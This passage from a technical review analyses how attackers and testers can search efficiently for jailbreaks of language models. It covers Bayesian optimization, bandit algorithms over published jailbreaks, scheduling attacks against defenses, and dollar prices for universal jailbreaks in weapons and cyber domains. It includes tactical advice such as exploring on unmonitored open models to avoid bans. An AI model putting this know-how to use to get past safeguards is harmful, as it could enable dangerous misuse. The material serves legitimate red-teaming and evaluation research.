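so the search queries the candidate with the highest optimistic estimate. In the example above, after the first result, the close candidate wins when √β is 1 (1.4 against 1.1), and the distant one narrowly wins when √β is 2 (2.09 against 2.0).

The regret of a query is the difference between the best possible score and the score of the input chosen. For a finite set of candidates, Srinivas and colleagues prove that the total regret R_T after T queries satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ for every T,

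R_T ≤ √(C × T × β_T × γ_T), with C = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²).

The term γ_T is the maximum information gain, the most information that any T queries could provide about the scores. If it grows slowly enough, the average regret R_T/T falls toward zero. The best input found scores at least as high as the average input queried, so its score approaches the best possible score.

The proof assumes that the scores are drawn from a Gaussian process with the same kernel the searcher uses, and that the noise is independent and normal with a known variance. Srinivas and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for any fixed function that is smooth enough as measured by the kernel, with bounded noise that need not be normal. A searcher testing a commercial model doesn't know the right kernel or how smooth the scores are, and has to estimate both from the results.

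The guarantee also requires a lot of exploration. For a million candidates, 20,000 queries and δ = 0.05, the theorem sets √β to about 8.6 standard deviations. Srinivas and colleagues got better results in their experiments after dividing β by five. On temperature data from 46 sensors, GP-UCB and expected improvement did about equally well.

How fast γ_T grows depends on the kernel and on the number of dimensions d, which here is the number of coordinates in the embedding. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the regret bounds are:

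- d√T if scores are a linear function of the coordinates;
- √(T(log T)^(d+1)) for the squared exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth scores;
- T^((ν + d(d+1))/(2ν + d(d+1))) for the Matérn kernel, where a smaller ν allows rougher scores.

Srinivas and colleagues call the regret bound's dependence on dimension weak for the squared exponential kernel, because d appears only in the exponent of log T. That is true for very large T, but at T = 20,000 queries the bound is below T only in three dimensions or fewer. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, halving the bound on average regret takes about 21 times as many queries in two dimensions and about 70 trillion times as many in ten.

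These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that a search in many dimensions must fail. Lee and colleagues used a Matérn kernel on embeddings with hundreds of coordinates and still saved queries. Their kernel fits a separate length scale to each coordinate, so coordinates that hardly affect the score have little influence on its predictions. The saving therefore depended on a regularity in the chatbots' replies that the theorem does not guarantee for other models.

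### When the surrogate has nothing to learn from

If scores on different inputs are unrelated, a query changes the prediction only for the input the searcher sent. Every untried candidate keeps its original mean and variance, so all have the same expected improvement and the choice between them is random. The regret bound leads to the same conclusion. When every candidate has variance 1, T queries to unrelated inputs give an information gain of (T/2) log(1 + σ⁻²), and substituting this for γ_T gives

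R_T ≤ 2T√β_T.

Dividing by T leaves a bound on average regret that no longer falls as the search goes on.

A small change in wording can turn an answer into a refusal, so prompts with similar meanings may not get similar results. The random variants that Hughes and colleagues sent, for instance, gave a black-box searcher no visible pattern to learn from. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (2024), a study of unwanted behavior in vision and language models, plain Bayesian optimization tended to get stuck near local optima and handled discrete choices, which are common in text, poorly. The researchers favored reinforcement learning because it explores over a longer range.

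Before building a search, a tester can check for smoothness, meaning whether inputs with nearby embeddings get similar results. *Understanding LLM Embeddings for Regression* (2024) compares differences in results with distances between embeddings on ordinary prediction tasks. Predictions were generally better when inputs with similar results had nearby embeddings. A tester could run the same check on stored red-team results without new queries, although those results could be misleading if the model's safeguards have since changed.

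Even if the scores are smooth, the surrogate learns little when nearly every reply is the same refusal. Identical scores give no basis for fitting the kernel because they don't show which differences between inputs matter. With a fixed kernel, each refusal lowers the uncertainty about similar inputs, so the search moves to inputs unlike those already tried. This saves queries only if the failures lie in regions large enough for a spread-out search to hit.

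When Lee and colleagues tested chatbots, their judge gave graded scores. One harmless reply could score closer to offensive than another, so the surrogate could improve before it found a failure. A safeguard classifier that returns the same message for every blocked query removes these differences. If one candidate in 10,000 gets through, 50 random starting queries have only about a 0.5% chance of including one that does.

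This matters most to an attacker who needs a single jailbreak. If every earlier reply is an identical refusal, the search ends with its first informative result, before that result can improve the surrogate's predictions. A red team that keeps searching can use the result to find related failures. Uniform refusals may therefore protect a model better against a first jailbreak than against later variants of it.

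### Better representations of text

Most later work tries to find a space in which scores vary more smoothly, and much of it is unrelated to safety. *Predicting from Strings* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents any candidate as text, embeds it with a language model and passes the embedding to a second network trained on past optimization problems. Across 20 tuning problems for machine learning and other systems, its median efficiency equalled that of a standard Gaussian process method. It was more flexible, though, and also handled problems such as ordering the stops on a route.

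General-purpose embeddings have too many dimensions for a surrogate fitted to few results. Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, note that a common one has 768 dimensions, and they train a small network to compress embeddings to ten numbers that predict how well a prompt works. Their method also tests many prompts on a few questions each and continues only with the better ones, much like the eight-request screen that Timm and colleagues used for jailbreaks. It found better prompts than eight alternative methods across ten ordinary benchmarks and three models, so a surrogate and a short initial screen can work together.

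*Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to name a few properties that might explain why some prompts score higher, and to rate every prompt on them. The Gaussian process searches the small space of possible ratings for a promising combination, and the language model writes a prompt to match. The language model also revises the list of properties as results arrive.

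With 30 evaluations per search, this method was best or statistically tied for best on all ten benchmark tasks. Replacing the surrogate's choices with random points in the same space caused one of the two largest drops in performance, so the surrogate contributed. But each evaluation ran the target model on hundreds of questions, so 30 evaluations meant several thousand queries. Lin and colleagues measured only benchmark accuracy. They mention safety-incident rates as a possible target but did not test the method on them.

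They also prove how much a poor representation can cost. If the language model's ratings differ from an ideal smooth representation by at most η, a prompt within δ of the best score in the approximate space is within

δ + 2BLη

of the best true score, where B and L measure how sharply scores can change. Further optimization can shrink δ, but only a better representation can shrink η.

*BOReFT* (2026) learns a small space of changes to a language model's internal representations, then uses Bayesian optimization to choose which change to apply when the model generates a candidate. It beat its baselines at a word-guessing game and at molecule design. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) describes an earlier method, BOPRO, that used Bayesian optimization in word search, molecule design and program search to choose which past outputs a language model should build on. None of these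 tasks involved safety failures.

Results from chemistry suggest that the embedding model needs training on relevant data. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that language models helped Bayesian optimization over molecules mainly when they had been trained on chemical data and were used only to produce embeddings for a Gaussian process. By analogy, an embedding that groups messages by topic may not help much in predicting which ones get past a safeguard.

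### Agents that use a surrogate

A language model can also propose candidates directly, using what it knows about the problem. In *LLINBO* (2025), methods with a language model were well ahead early in the search on synthetic and tuning problems, but the model was not reliable enough to run the search alone, so *LLINBO* pairs it with a Gaussian process.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent control of the whole search. The agent can get a proposal from the Gaussian process and accept, change or reject it. It can also narrow the range of candidates, switch acquisition functions or redefine the goal partway through. The agent matched leading Bayesian optimization methods without background knowledge, and it outperformed a standard method when given hints in plain language. The reported benchmarks were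 synthetic and real-world optimization problems, not searches for safety failures.

An agent of this kind could help with the refusal problem because it can use knowledge about a model before the surrogate has any informative results. Whether it would need fewer queries than an agent without a surrogate depends on how informative the target's replies are, and these benchmarks do not measure that.

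Two other recent studies did test safety failures. One, *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026), took several tools for improving ordinary prompts and used them to draw out unsafe replies. Repeated refinement led to replies that were judged more dangerous than those from the original prompts, with the largest increase on models with downloadable weights. This supports adaptive search in general but does not show how much a surrogate adds.

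The closest successor to Bayesian red teaming is *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework that uses Gaussian processes to select or write test inputs likely to exceed a chosen level of severity. On benchmarks for reasoning, safety and classification, it found more diverse failures than competing methods on a smaller budget. The same Gaussian processes can also estimate overall performance. They are pre-trained on other evaluations, so a search has information to use before it finds its first failure. This helps only if a new model tends to fail on the same kinds of input as earlier ones. Similar requests were hard for most of the models that Hughes and colleagues tested, so some of this information would probably carry over.

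## Bandit algorithms: choosing among known attacks

Gaussian-process search works only when similar inputs get similar results. An attacker who already has a list of jailbreaks can do without that assumption by trying each one on many requests and counting how often it succeeds. Choosing which jailbreak to use next is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces K machines (the arms) with unknown payout rates and picks one for each coin. For the attacker, each jailbreak is an arm, and each query shows how one jailbreak did on a request but not how the other K − 1 would have done.

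*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the bandit problem to a 1933 paper on clinical trials, where a doctor has to choose a treatment for each new patient while still learning which treatment works best.

### Three goals with different costs

An attacker with many requests wants as many successes as possible, which means keeping total regret low:

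regret after n queries = Σ Δ_i × (expected number of times the searcher uses arm i),

where Δ_i is the gap between the best arm's success rate, μ*, and arm i's success rate, μ_i. Some regret is unavoidable, because the searcher has to try the weaker arms to find out that they are weaker. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that does well on every set of success rates must, in a long enough search, use each weaker arm at least about

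ln n / kl(μ_i, μ*)

times, where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose an attacker has 70 jailbreaks and 9,036 queries, and the best jailbreak works 70% of the time. If the other 69 each work 20% of the time, the formula gives about 17 tries for each, or 1,200 queries in total. If they each work 50% of the time, it gives about 105 tries for each, or 7,200 queries, which is most of the total available. These numbers are rough because the formula is exact only as the number of queries approaches infinity. When the success rates are closer, the attacker loses fewer expected successes each time they try a weaker jailbreak, but they try weaker jailbreaks many more times.

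A tester may instead want to identify a model's worst weakness, regardless of how many attacks succeed along the way. This means naming the best arm with an error probability of at most δ. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) concludes that good strategies for this goal have to be quite different from strategies that minimize regret. An algorithm that minimizes regret uses weaker arms as rarely as it can, so it is slow to gather the evidence needed to distinguish the best arm from those nearly as good.

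Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A Positive Resolution of the Gap-Entropy Conjecture*, proved how many samples this takes when results have normally distributed noise with variance 1. Averaged over all ways of labelling the arms, the smallest possible expected number is, up to a constant factor,

H × (ln(1/δ) + Ent), with H = Σ 1/Δ_i².

The sum runs over the weaker arms. Ent, the gap entropy, measures how widely the gaps differ in size. It is zero when all the gaps lie in the same factor-of-two band and ln d when d bands contribute equally to H. Aronow and colleagues also give a single algorithm that comes within a constant factor of this number, apart from a term that depends only on the smallest gap. The algorithm also works when each result is either a success or a failure.

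Because H sums the inverse squares of the gaps, a single arm close to the best can account for most of the queries needed. An arm 20 percentage points behind the best adds 25 to H, so 68 of them add 1,700. A single arm two points behind adds 2,500. The tester would then spend most of the queries distinguishing between two almost equally effective jailbreaks, a difference that matters little to an attacker.

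Often an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works well enough. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, show that if m of n arms are good and beat the rest by ε, finding one takes about

(n/m) × 1/ε²

samples, and finding k of them takes about k times as many. With 10,000 known attacks, 500 of them good and 20 points better than the rest, this comes to about 500 queries. The searcher can therefore ignore most of the list. But proving that the chosen attack is within ε of the best takes at least 10,000 queries, because any untried attack might be far better. A defender who wants to know how bad the worst attack is has to pay that cost, and an attacker does not.

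Katz-Samuels and Jamieson measured the difference in simulations using reader ratings of 9,061 entries in a cartoon caption contest. Over a wide range of ε, their algorithm settled on a good caption several orders of magnitude sooner than a standard algorithm did. The standard algorithm needed several million samples to prove that its choice was within about 0.32 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

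Showing that an attack exceeds a fixed threshold takes far fewer tests than finding the best attack, because the tester doesn't have to rule out better ones. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (2017) gives a lower bound on the number of tests needed. If only one attack exceeds a 75% threshold, and it works 85% of the time, the bound is 44 tests at a 5% error rate. Timm and colleagues planned 103 tests for the same comparison, which is consistent with the bound.

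### How the algorithms choose

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, dropped the assumption that each arm has a fixed success rate. Their algorithm, EXP3, has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of results, even one that an opponent wrote in advance. Every arm starts with a weight w_i of 1, and each round has three steps:

1. Choose arm i with probability p_i = (1 − γ) × w_i/Σw + γ/K.
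2. Observe the result x, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and divide it by p_i.
3. Multiply w_i by exp(γx/(p_i K)).

The division compensates for how rarely the algorithm tries some arms. A success on an arm with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 successes, so the estimate for every arm is correct on average. The parameter γ is the share of choices made completely at random, which prevents the algorithm from abandoning an arm after a few unlucky failures.

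Thompson sampling, the method from the 1933 paper, does assume fixed success rates. It keeps a Beta distribution for each arm, draws one possible success rate from each distribution, and uses the arm with the highest draw. A success adds 1 to parameter a of that arm's distribution, and a failure adds 1 to parameter b. Arms with few results have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce the highest draw and get another try.

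LinUCB can choose different jailbreaks for different requests. It represents each request-jailbreak pair as a short list of numbers and predicts success with a separate linear formula for each jailbreak. Like GP-UCB, it then adds a bonus for uncertainty.

### Seventy jailbreaks on fifteen models

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a person without expertise could use these algorithms to choose among published jailbreaks. The researchers collected 70 jailbreaks and tested them on 15 open-weight models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. In an exploration phase, the algorithm tried one jailbreak on each of 9,036 harmful requests. The researchers then froze what it had learned and applied it to 1,239 other requests, with one query each. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on every exploration request would have taken 632,520 queries.

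In the main test, Thompson sampling's ASR was 37 percentage points higher than that of uniform random choice, and EXP3's was 27 points higher. In a variant where the exploration requests came from different subject areas than the test requests, Thompson sampling averaged 84.6%, EXP3 73.0% and LinUCB 69.7%. A reference algorithm that used the results of all 70 jailbreaks on every exploration request averaged 86.2%, which is 1.6 points higher than Thompson sampling, but it needed 70 times as many queries.

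The average results in the main test were within about six points of these, which puts uniform choice at very roughly 47%. The same models answered 44% of the test requests with no jailbreak, which means that many of the requests met little resistance. Picking a published jailbreak at random was therefore hardly better than using none, and nearly all the benefit came from choosing well.

No single jailbreak averaged more than 73% success across the 15 models. The bandit algorithms could exceed that because they learned a separate choice for each model. On one 20-billion-parameter model, Thompson sampling reached 49%, while one of the strongest jailbreaks overall worked on only 6% of requests. LinUCB could also adapt its choice to each request, but it did not outperform Thompson sampling. It had to fit 70 separate linear models to 9,036 results. Shukla and colleagues were unsure why methods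 that used information about the request often did worse.

The highest average success rate in the study, 97%, came from allowing five different jailbreaks per request and counting a success if any of them worked. Much of this comes from the extra attempts. If a random jailbreak works 47% of the time and attempts are independent, five random ones will succeed on 96% of requests. The true rate for random choice is lower because requests differ in difficulty. The bandit algorithms still beat uniform choice with five attempts, but learning has less room to improve the success rate.

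Exploration also has to be a better use of queries than the alternatives. An attacker who wanted answers to only the 1,239 test requests could have skipped it and spent the same 10,275 queries trying about eight random jailbreaks per request. When Shukla and colleagues removed the exploration phase and had the algorithms learn directly on the test requests, the ASR of every algorithm that saw one result per request dropped sharply. With only 1,239 queries, each jailbreak was tried fewer than 18 times on average.

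### Whether a bandit beats a simple trial

Shukla and colleagues also considered a budgeted brute-force attack, which tries all 70 jailbreaks on the first 129 exploration requests and keeps the one with the most successes. This takes 9,030 queries, almost exactly the bandit's budget. They rejected it because an unlucky order of requests can lead it to choose a poor jailbreak. They found such an order for one model, on which brute force achieved an ASR of 5.1%, against 67.2% for Thompson sampling.

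An attacker could prevent this failure by shuffling the requests. With 129 randomly chosen requests, the standard error of each jailbreak's measured success rate is at most 4.4 percentage points, so a jailbreak that works 5% of the time has practically no chance of scoring higher than one that works 67% of the time. The argument for preferring bandits was also that some, such as EXP3, have guarantees that hold for any order of requests, but the comparison used Thompson sampling, whose guarantees assume fixed success rates.

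The experiment therefore does not show that a bandit finds better jailbreaks than brute force run on shuffled requests with the same number of queries. The bandit's one clear advantage is that more of its exploration queries succeed, which matters to an attacker who also wants answers to those requests. A searcher who only wants a good jailbreak at the end could also improve on brute force by dropping weak candidates early.

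Two further tests made good jailbreaks scarce. Shukla and colleagues called a jailbreak good if it averaged at least 60% across the models, which 16 of the 70 did. Reducing the number of good jailbreaks, even to zero, barely changed the bandits' ASR. But the other 54 could include some just below the threshold, or some that worked very well on one model and poorly on others, so this was not a search for a rare effective jailbreak among many useless ones. The harsher test kept only the ten weakest jailbreaks. Uniform choice fell to about 20%, while EXP3, LinUCB and Thompson sampling stayed at about 50%. This shows that the bandits can avoid jailbreaks that lower the ASR, but 50% is only six points above the result with no jailbreak.

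### How loose the guarantee is

Auer and colleagues prove that EXP3's expected regret after T queries is at most

2√(e − 1) × √(TK ln K).

With K = 70 and T = 9,036, this bound is about 4,300 successes, or 48 percentage points of ASR. The best single jailbreak averaged 79% on the full set of requests. If a model's best arm had that ASR, the theorem would guarantee EXP3 an ASR of only 31% during exploration. The models answered 56% of those requests on average with no jailbreak.

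Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a tighter bound, √(2TK ln K), for a slightly different version of the algorithm. That reduces the possible loss to 26 points and raises the guarantee to 53%, still less than the result of sending the requests unchanged. Limiting the possible loss to five points would take about 238,000 queries under the tighter bound. Under the original bound it would take about 818,000, more than testing every jailbreak on every request.

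A tighter proof can't close most of this gap. Auer and colleagues also show that every algorithm has some set of success rates for which its regret is at least a constant times √(KT), and √(KT) is 795 here. EXP3 did far better than its guarantee because the experiment was much easier than the worst case. Many jailbreaks were useful, and success rates did not change during the search.

The theorem sets γ to about 0.14 at this size, so EXP3 keeps choosing at random 14% of the time. This alone would put it about five points behind an algorithm that always used the best jailbreak, which explains part of the gap between EXP3 and Thompson sampling. Shukla and colleagues print a formula for γ that leaves out T and gives a value of 1, which would make every choice random. This is probably a misprint, since their EXP3 clearly learned.

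### Starting from past success rates

Most attackers and testers know something about which jailbreaks have worked before. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measures how much that knowledge helps when a searcher can make only five attempts per request. It uses a fixed library of 30 attacks and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Some attacks send several messages, so five attempts can take more than five queries.

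The researchers compared four ways of ordering the attacks. The simplest sorts them by their success rates on 50 other requests. The second has a language model rank the attacks for each request, using those rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target. The third, Thompson sampling, starts from the past rates and updates them after each result. The last combines the language model's ranking with a score for successes and failures so far.

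To turn a past success rate p into a starting point for Thompson sampling, the study sets

a = κp + ε and b = κ(1 − p) + ε, with κ = 5 and ε = 1.

Past results therefore carry the weight of only five attempts, however many the researchers made. An attack with a past success rate of 80% starts at Beta(5, 2), and one with a rate of 20% starts at Beta(2, 5). The weaker attack has a 4% chance of getting the higher draw. If the stronger one then fails three times, it moves to Beta(5, 5), and the weaker attack's chance rises to 17%. All the draws for a request happen before the first attempt, so a result affects only later requests.

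The table gives the percentage of requests on which each method succeeded against GPT-5.2, on the first attempt and within five attempts. Backtranslation is a defense that infers the underlying request from the model's reply. SmoothLLM tests several slightly altered copies of the input, and LlamaGuard is a safeguard classifier.

| Defense | Past rates only | Thompson sampling | Language model | Language model with feedback |
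|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36 / 77 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 39 / 79 | 44 / 79.8 |
| Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 31 / 67 | 39 / 67 |
| SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27 / 54 | 27.6 / 55 |
| LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 5 / 28 | 14 / 34.6 |

Without an added defense, sorting attacks by their past success rates worked almost as well as any other method within five attempts. When the researchers ordered the attacks at random instead, the ASR within five attempts fell from 77% to 19%. Thompson sampling without past rates reached 64%, so learning during the search recovered most of the loss.

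The random baseline may partly reflect luck. On another target, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, random order succeeded on 15% of requests at the first attempt and 72% by the third. If every request had its own random order, three attempts should succeed at most about three times as often as one, or on about 45% of requests. The researchers probably used the same order for many or all requests, which would make the baseline depend heavily on which attacks happened to come first.

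Past success rates also take effort to collect. Measuring 30 attacks on 50 requests takes 1,500 attempts, while Thompson sampling made only about 250 in the whole test against undefended GPT-5.2. Having the past rates gained it about 14 more successes. That gain is too small to justify collecting the data for one short search, but it is worthwhile for someone who can reuse the data or copy published results.

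### How past results go stale

Adding defenses made the old ranking of attacks less useful because the defenses weakened some attacks more than others. With LlamaGuard, the attack with the highest past success rate dropped out of the top ten. Trying attacks in order of past success rate succeeded on 19% of requests within five attempts, 58 percentage points lower than without the defense. The best adaptive method recovered about 16 of those points. More feedback might recover some of the remaining loss, but much of it is probably because the defense blocks more attacks.

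Thompson sampling gained little in several conditions because it had few results to learn from, with about 250 attempts spread over 30 attacks, or around eight per attack on average. Exploration can also hurt when the past ranking is good. On Gemma-4-26B, Thompson sampling succeeded on the first attempt 49.8% of the time, compared with 59% for past rates alone. Its results also depended on request order. Across five orders, its ASR within five attempts varied by seven points with LlamaGuard, about as much as its average gain over the past ranking.

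The language model's ranking was more stable, partly because feedback could not change it much. The combined method gives adjacent places in the ranking scores one point apart and adds

ln((1 + successes)/(1 + failures)).

An attack that fails 20 times without a success loses only three points, which drops it about three places. This protects the ranking from a few unlucky results, but the ranking would also adjust more slowly to a large change in the defenses.

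Without an added defense, the combined method cut the tokens (units of text) used for attacks on GPT-5.2 from 3,535 per request to 2,446, but its language model used another 11,885 to choose the attacks. About 90% of those came from a cache, which makes them cheaper. Thompson sampling used 2,426 attack tokens and needed no language model to choose. The language model is therefore most useful to a searcher who can make only a few attempts, even if each one is cheap.

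### From the experiments to a real attacker

In both experiments, a judge reported after every attempt whether it had worked. The judge in the study by Shukla and colleagues was about 94% accurate on a validation set, but it supplied both the feedback and the final scores, so a bandit algorithm could learn to favor jailbreaks that the judge wrongly accepted. For example, if a jailbreak truly works on 30% of requests and the judge wrongly accepts half of its other replies, it scores 65%. The algorithm would then prefer it to a correctly scored jailbreak that works 60% of the time. An attacker who lacks the expertise to check a technical answer could make the same error.

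The list of attacks was also fixed. Real attackers can add new jailbreaks during a search, and old ones may stop being usable. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (2024) studies algorithms for arms that come and go, such as a drug that becomes available partway through a trial. Shukla and colleagues suggest that their attack could be extended this way but did not test the extension. If the model resists every known attack, the attacker has to invent a new one.

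These algorithms have a more serious problem when defenses change during a search. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling*, each defense stayed the same while the searcher adapted to it. A provider that notices a successful jailbreak can block it, which makes the searcher's best evidence misleading. If an attack has 80 successes and 20 failures, Thompson sampling with a uniform prior estimates its success rate at 79%. If the provider then blocks the attack completely, that estimate falls to 50% only after another 60 failures.

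*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes non-stationary bandits, which are methods for success rates that change over time. A searcher can adapt faster by giving old results less weight, but then effectively has fewer results to learn from. Auer and colleagues prove a bound that grows roughly with the square root of the number of times the best arm changes during the search.

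Regret also means something different when the provider reacts to the attacker. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out, regret compares the attacker with someone who used the best arm throughout, but a provider that reacts would have treated that person differently. A jailbreak that worked 80% of the time in occasional use might have lasted only a day if the attacker had used it for every request. Low regret against a provider that reacts therefore doesn't show that the attacker did nearly as well as possible.

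Account bans would make exploration harder. If a provider closed an account after 50 harmful requests, 9,036 exploration queries would use up about 180 accounts. An attacker can avoid this by exploring on a model that nobody monitors. When Shukla and colleagues had EXP3 explore on a model from the target's family that was less than half the target's size, its ASR on the target was 87%, two points lower than when it explored on the target.

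Results carried over less well to a commercial system. EXP3 weights learned on an 8-billion-parameter open model gave an ASR of 21% on Grok, which varied considerably with model settings and time of day. The test was small and had no comparison to random choice, so it does not show how much the exploration helped. Bans and changing defenses can make the search harder for attackers who must explore on the target itself, but an attacker with a similar enough open model can do most of the learning on it before querying the provider.

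## Putting a dollar price on a universal jailbreak

A bandit algorithm can pick the best of 70 published jailbreaks, but an attacker who wants steady help with a dangerous project needs a jailbreak that works on most requests, and may have to build it. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates the cost of finding one for four commercial models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The test covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

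### Building and testing the candidates

Timm and colleagues assembled their candidates from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. They tested the 1,000 random draws from more than 100 million valid combinations and another 500 candidates composed by one experienced red-teamer, who favored blocks that had worked before and left out those likely to do badly. Each set is spread about evenly across 23 basic types of attack, so the expert could not just repeat the strongest type.

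In each domain, half of the 72 requests ask for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful aim. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok gave harmful help on 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude on none.

The researchers first run the screen of eight requests per domain and keep candidates that succeed on at least four. They then try these on 24 new requests from the same domain and keep those that succeed on at least 12. Finally, they run the remaining candidates on all 72 requests. A universal jailbreak must succeed on at least 75% of them, or 54.

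Running all 1,500 candidates on every request would take 540,000 queries per model, while the first stage takes 60,000. If the judge makes no mistakes, a good candidate that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, and a weak one that works on 20% has a 6% chance.

### From queries to dollars

Timm and colleagues measure cost in two ways. The simpler one divides the total spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The result is $58 per jailbreak for Grok, where 63 of the 1,000 random candidates were universal in at least one domain, and $278 for Gemini, where 18 were. The totals were therefore about $3,700 and $5,000.

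The second measure estimates what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak in a particular domain, stopping at the first success. In simplified notation, the formula is

price = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R,

where c is the average price of a query, s is the share of candidates that pass the eight-query screen, V is the number of candidates in the pool, W is the number expected to pass both the screen and a longer confirmation test, and R is a correction for near-duplicates.

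The price per query is calculated from the tokens each query used and the provider's rates. Screening a candidate takes 8 queries, and confirming one that passes takes another 95. If 10% pass the screen, the attacker uses an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per candidate, compared with 103 if every candidate is confirmed in full.

The 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The researchers wanted at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that works on 75% of requests, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works on 85%. The corresponding normal quantiles are 1.645 and 0.842, so the number of tests is

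((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10)² ≈ 102.6,

which rounds up to 103. The result depends heavily on the ten-point margin. Telling 80% from 75% would take 441 tests, and telling 95% from 75% would take 21. With 10% of candidates passing the screen, that choice alone moves the average number of queries per candidate from about 9 to 51.

The passing threshold in the price formula is too low to give the certainty this calculation implies. A candidate passes with 78 successes out of 103, just over 75%, so one that truly works on 75% of requests would pass almost half the time. Keeping false acceptances to 5% would require about 85 successes.

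V/W is the average number of candidates an attacker has to try. The researchers calculate W by adding up the candidates' estimated chances of passing, counting measured success rates of 90% or more as 100% and those of 50% or less as zero.

This adjustment helps explain why, in the sensitivity analysis, raising the threshold for universality from 60% to 90% lowers the price, even though a more reliable jailbreak should cost an attacker more. At a 90% threshold, the sample-size formula requires only 25 confirmation tests, and any candidate measured at 90% counts as perfect and is certain to pass. The models ranked in the same order at every threshold tested, so the pricing formula is better suited to comparing models than to predicting what an attacker would pay.

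### The correction for near-duplicates

Ten working candidates may be ten different weaknesses or versions of the same one. To find out which, Timm and colleagues compare the building blocks of each pair of candidates, leaving out any that all candidates share. A pair's similarity is the number of blocks they have in common divided by the number that appear in either. If two candidates have four blocks each and share two, their similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33.

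The correction R is the ratio of two effective sample sizes, one that ignores similarity and one that discounts it. If n working candidates have equal weight and every pair has similarity ρ, it simplifies to

R = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With ten working candidates and a similarity of 0.2, the correction multiplies the price by 2.8. If all ten were identical, it would multiply the price by ten, as though the pool contained only one working candidate.

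In the search that the researchers' formula describes, an attacker tries candidates in random order, so the expected wait for the first success depends on how many candidates work, not on how similar they are. Finding the first of ten similar successes takes just as long, on average, as finding the first of ten different ones. The researchers reason that one slightly larger needle in a haystack is harder to find than many scattered ones, but that is true only of other kinds of search.

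With the correction, the price also barely changes with the number of working candidates once that number is large. In a pool of 1,000 with a similarity of 0.2, the corrected search length is 20 × 10.8 = 216 candidates if 50 work. If all 1,000 worked, the first attempt would succeed, but the corrected length would still be about 201.

The simpler measure, total spending divided by the number of successes, is therefore useful for an attacker searching at random. If 63 of 1,000 randomly ordered candidates work, the attacker should expect to spend almost exactly 1/63 of the total to reach the first success. So $58 is a fair estimate of what this attacker would spend on Grok to find a jailbreak for at least one of the five domains. Near-duplicates matter more to the provider, which might block ten versions of one weakness with a single fix. They also make the estimate less certain, because ten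 similar successes are weaker evidence about the rest of the 100 million combinations than ten different ones.

### Prices by model and domain

The table gives the estimated price of one universal jailbreak for an attacker who screens candidates first and for one who runs all 103 tests on every candidate.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, unscreened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unscreened |
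|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The price of a universal jailbreak is above $14,200 in every domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither the random nor the expert candidates included one that worked on them. The researchers screened these two models at a medium reasoning level and the other two at a high level. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference in settings does not explain why these two were more resistant.

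Screening cuts the price by a factor of 4.6 to 10.7. The most it could save is a factor of 103/8, or about 13, if almost no candidates passed. Gemini comes close to this in the chemical and cyber domains, where the savings imply that only about 2% of candidates passed. For Grok in the cyber domain, about 15% passed, so the attacker pays for more confirmation tests.

Even one query per candidate makes a good screen. Across the five domains, the median price for Grok falls from $925 with no screen to $129 with one query, $122 with three and $164 with the eight that the researchers used. With 30 queries it rises to $323, because the screen becomes expensive. A three-query screen would reject about 16% of candidates that work on 75% of requests. An attacker can move on to other candidates, but a tester who wants to count a model's weaknesses would undercount them.

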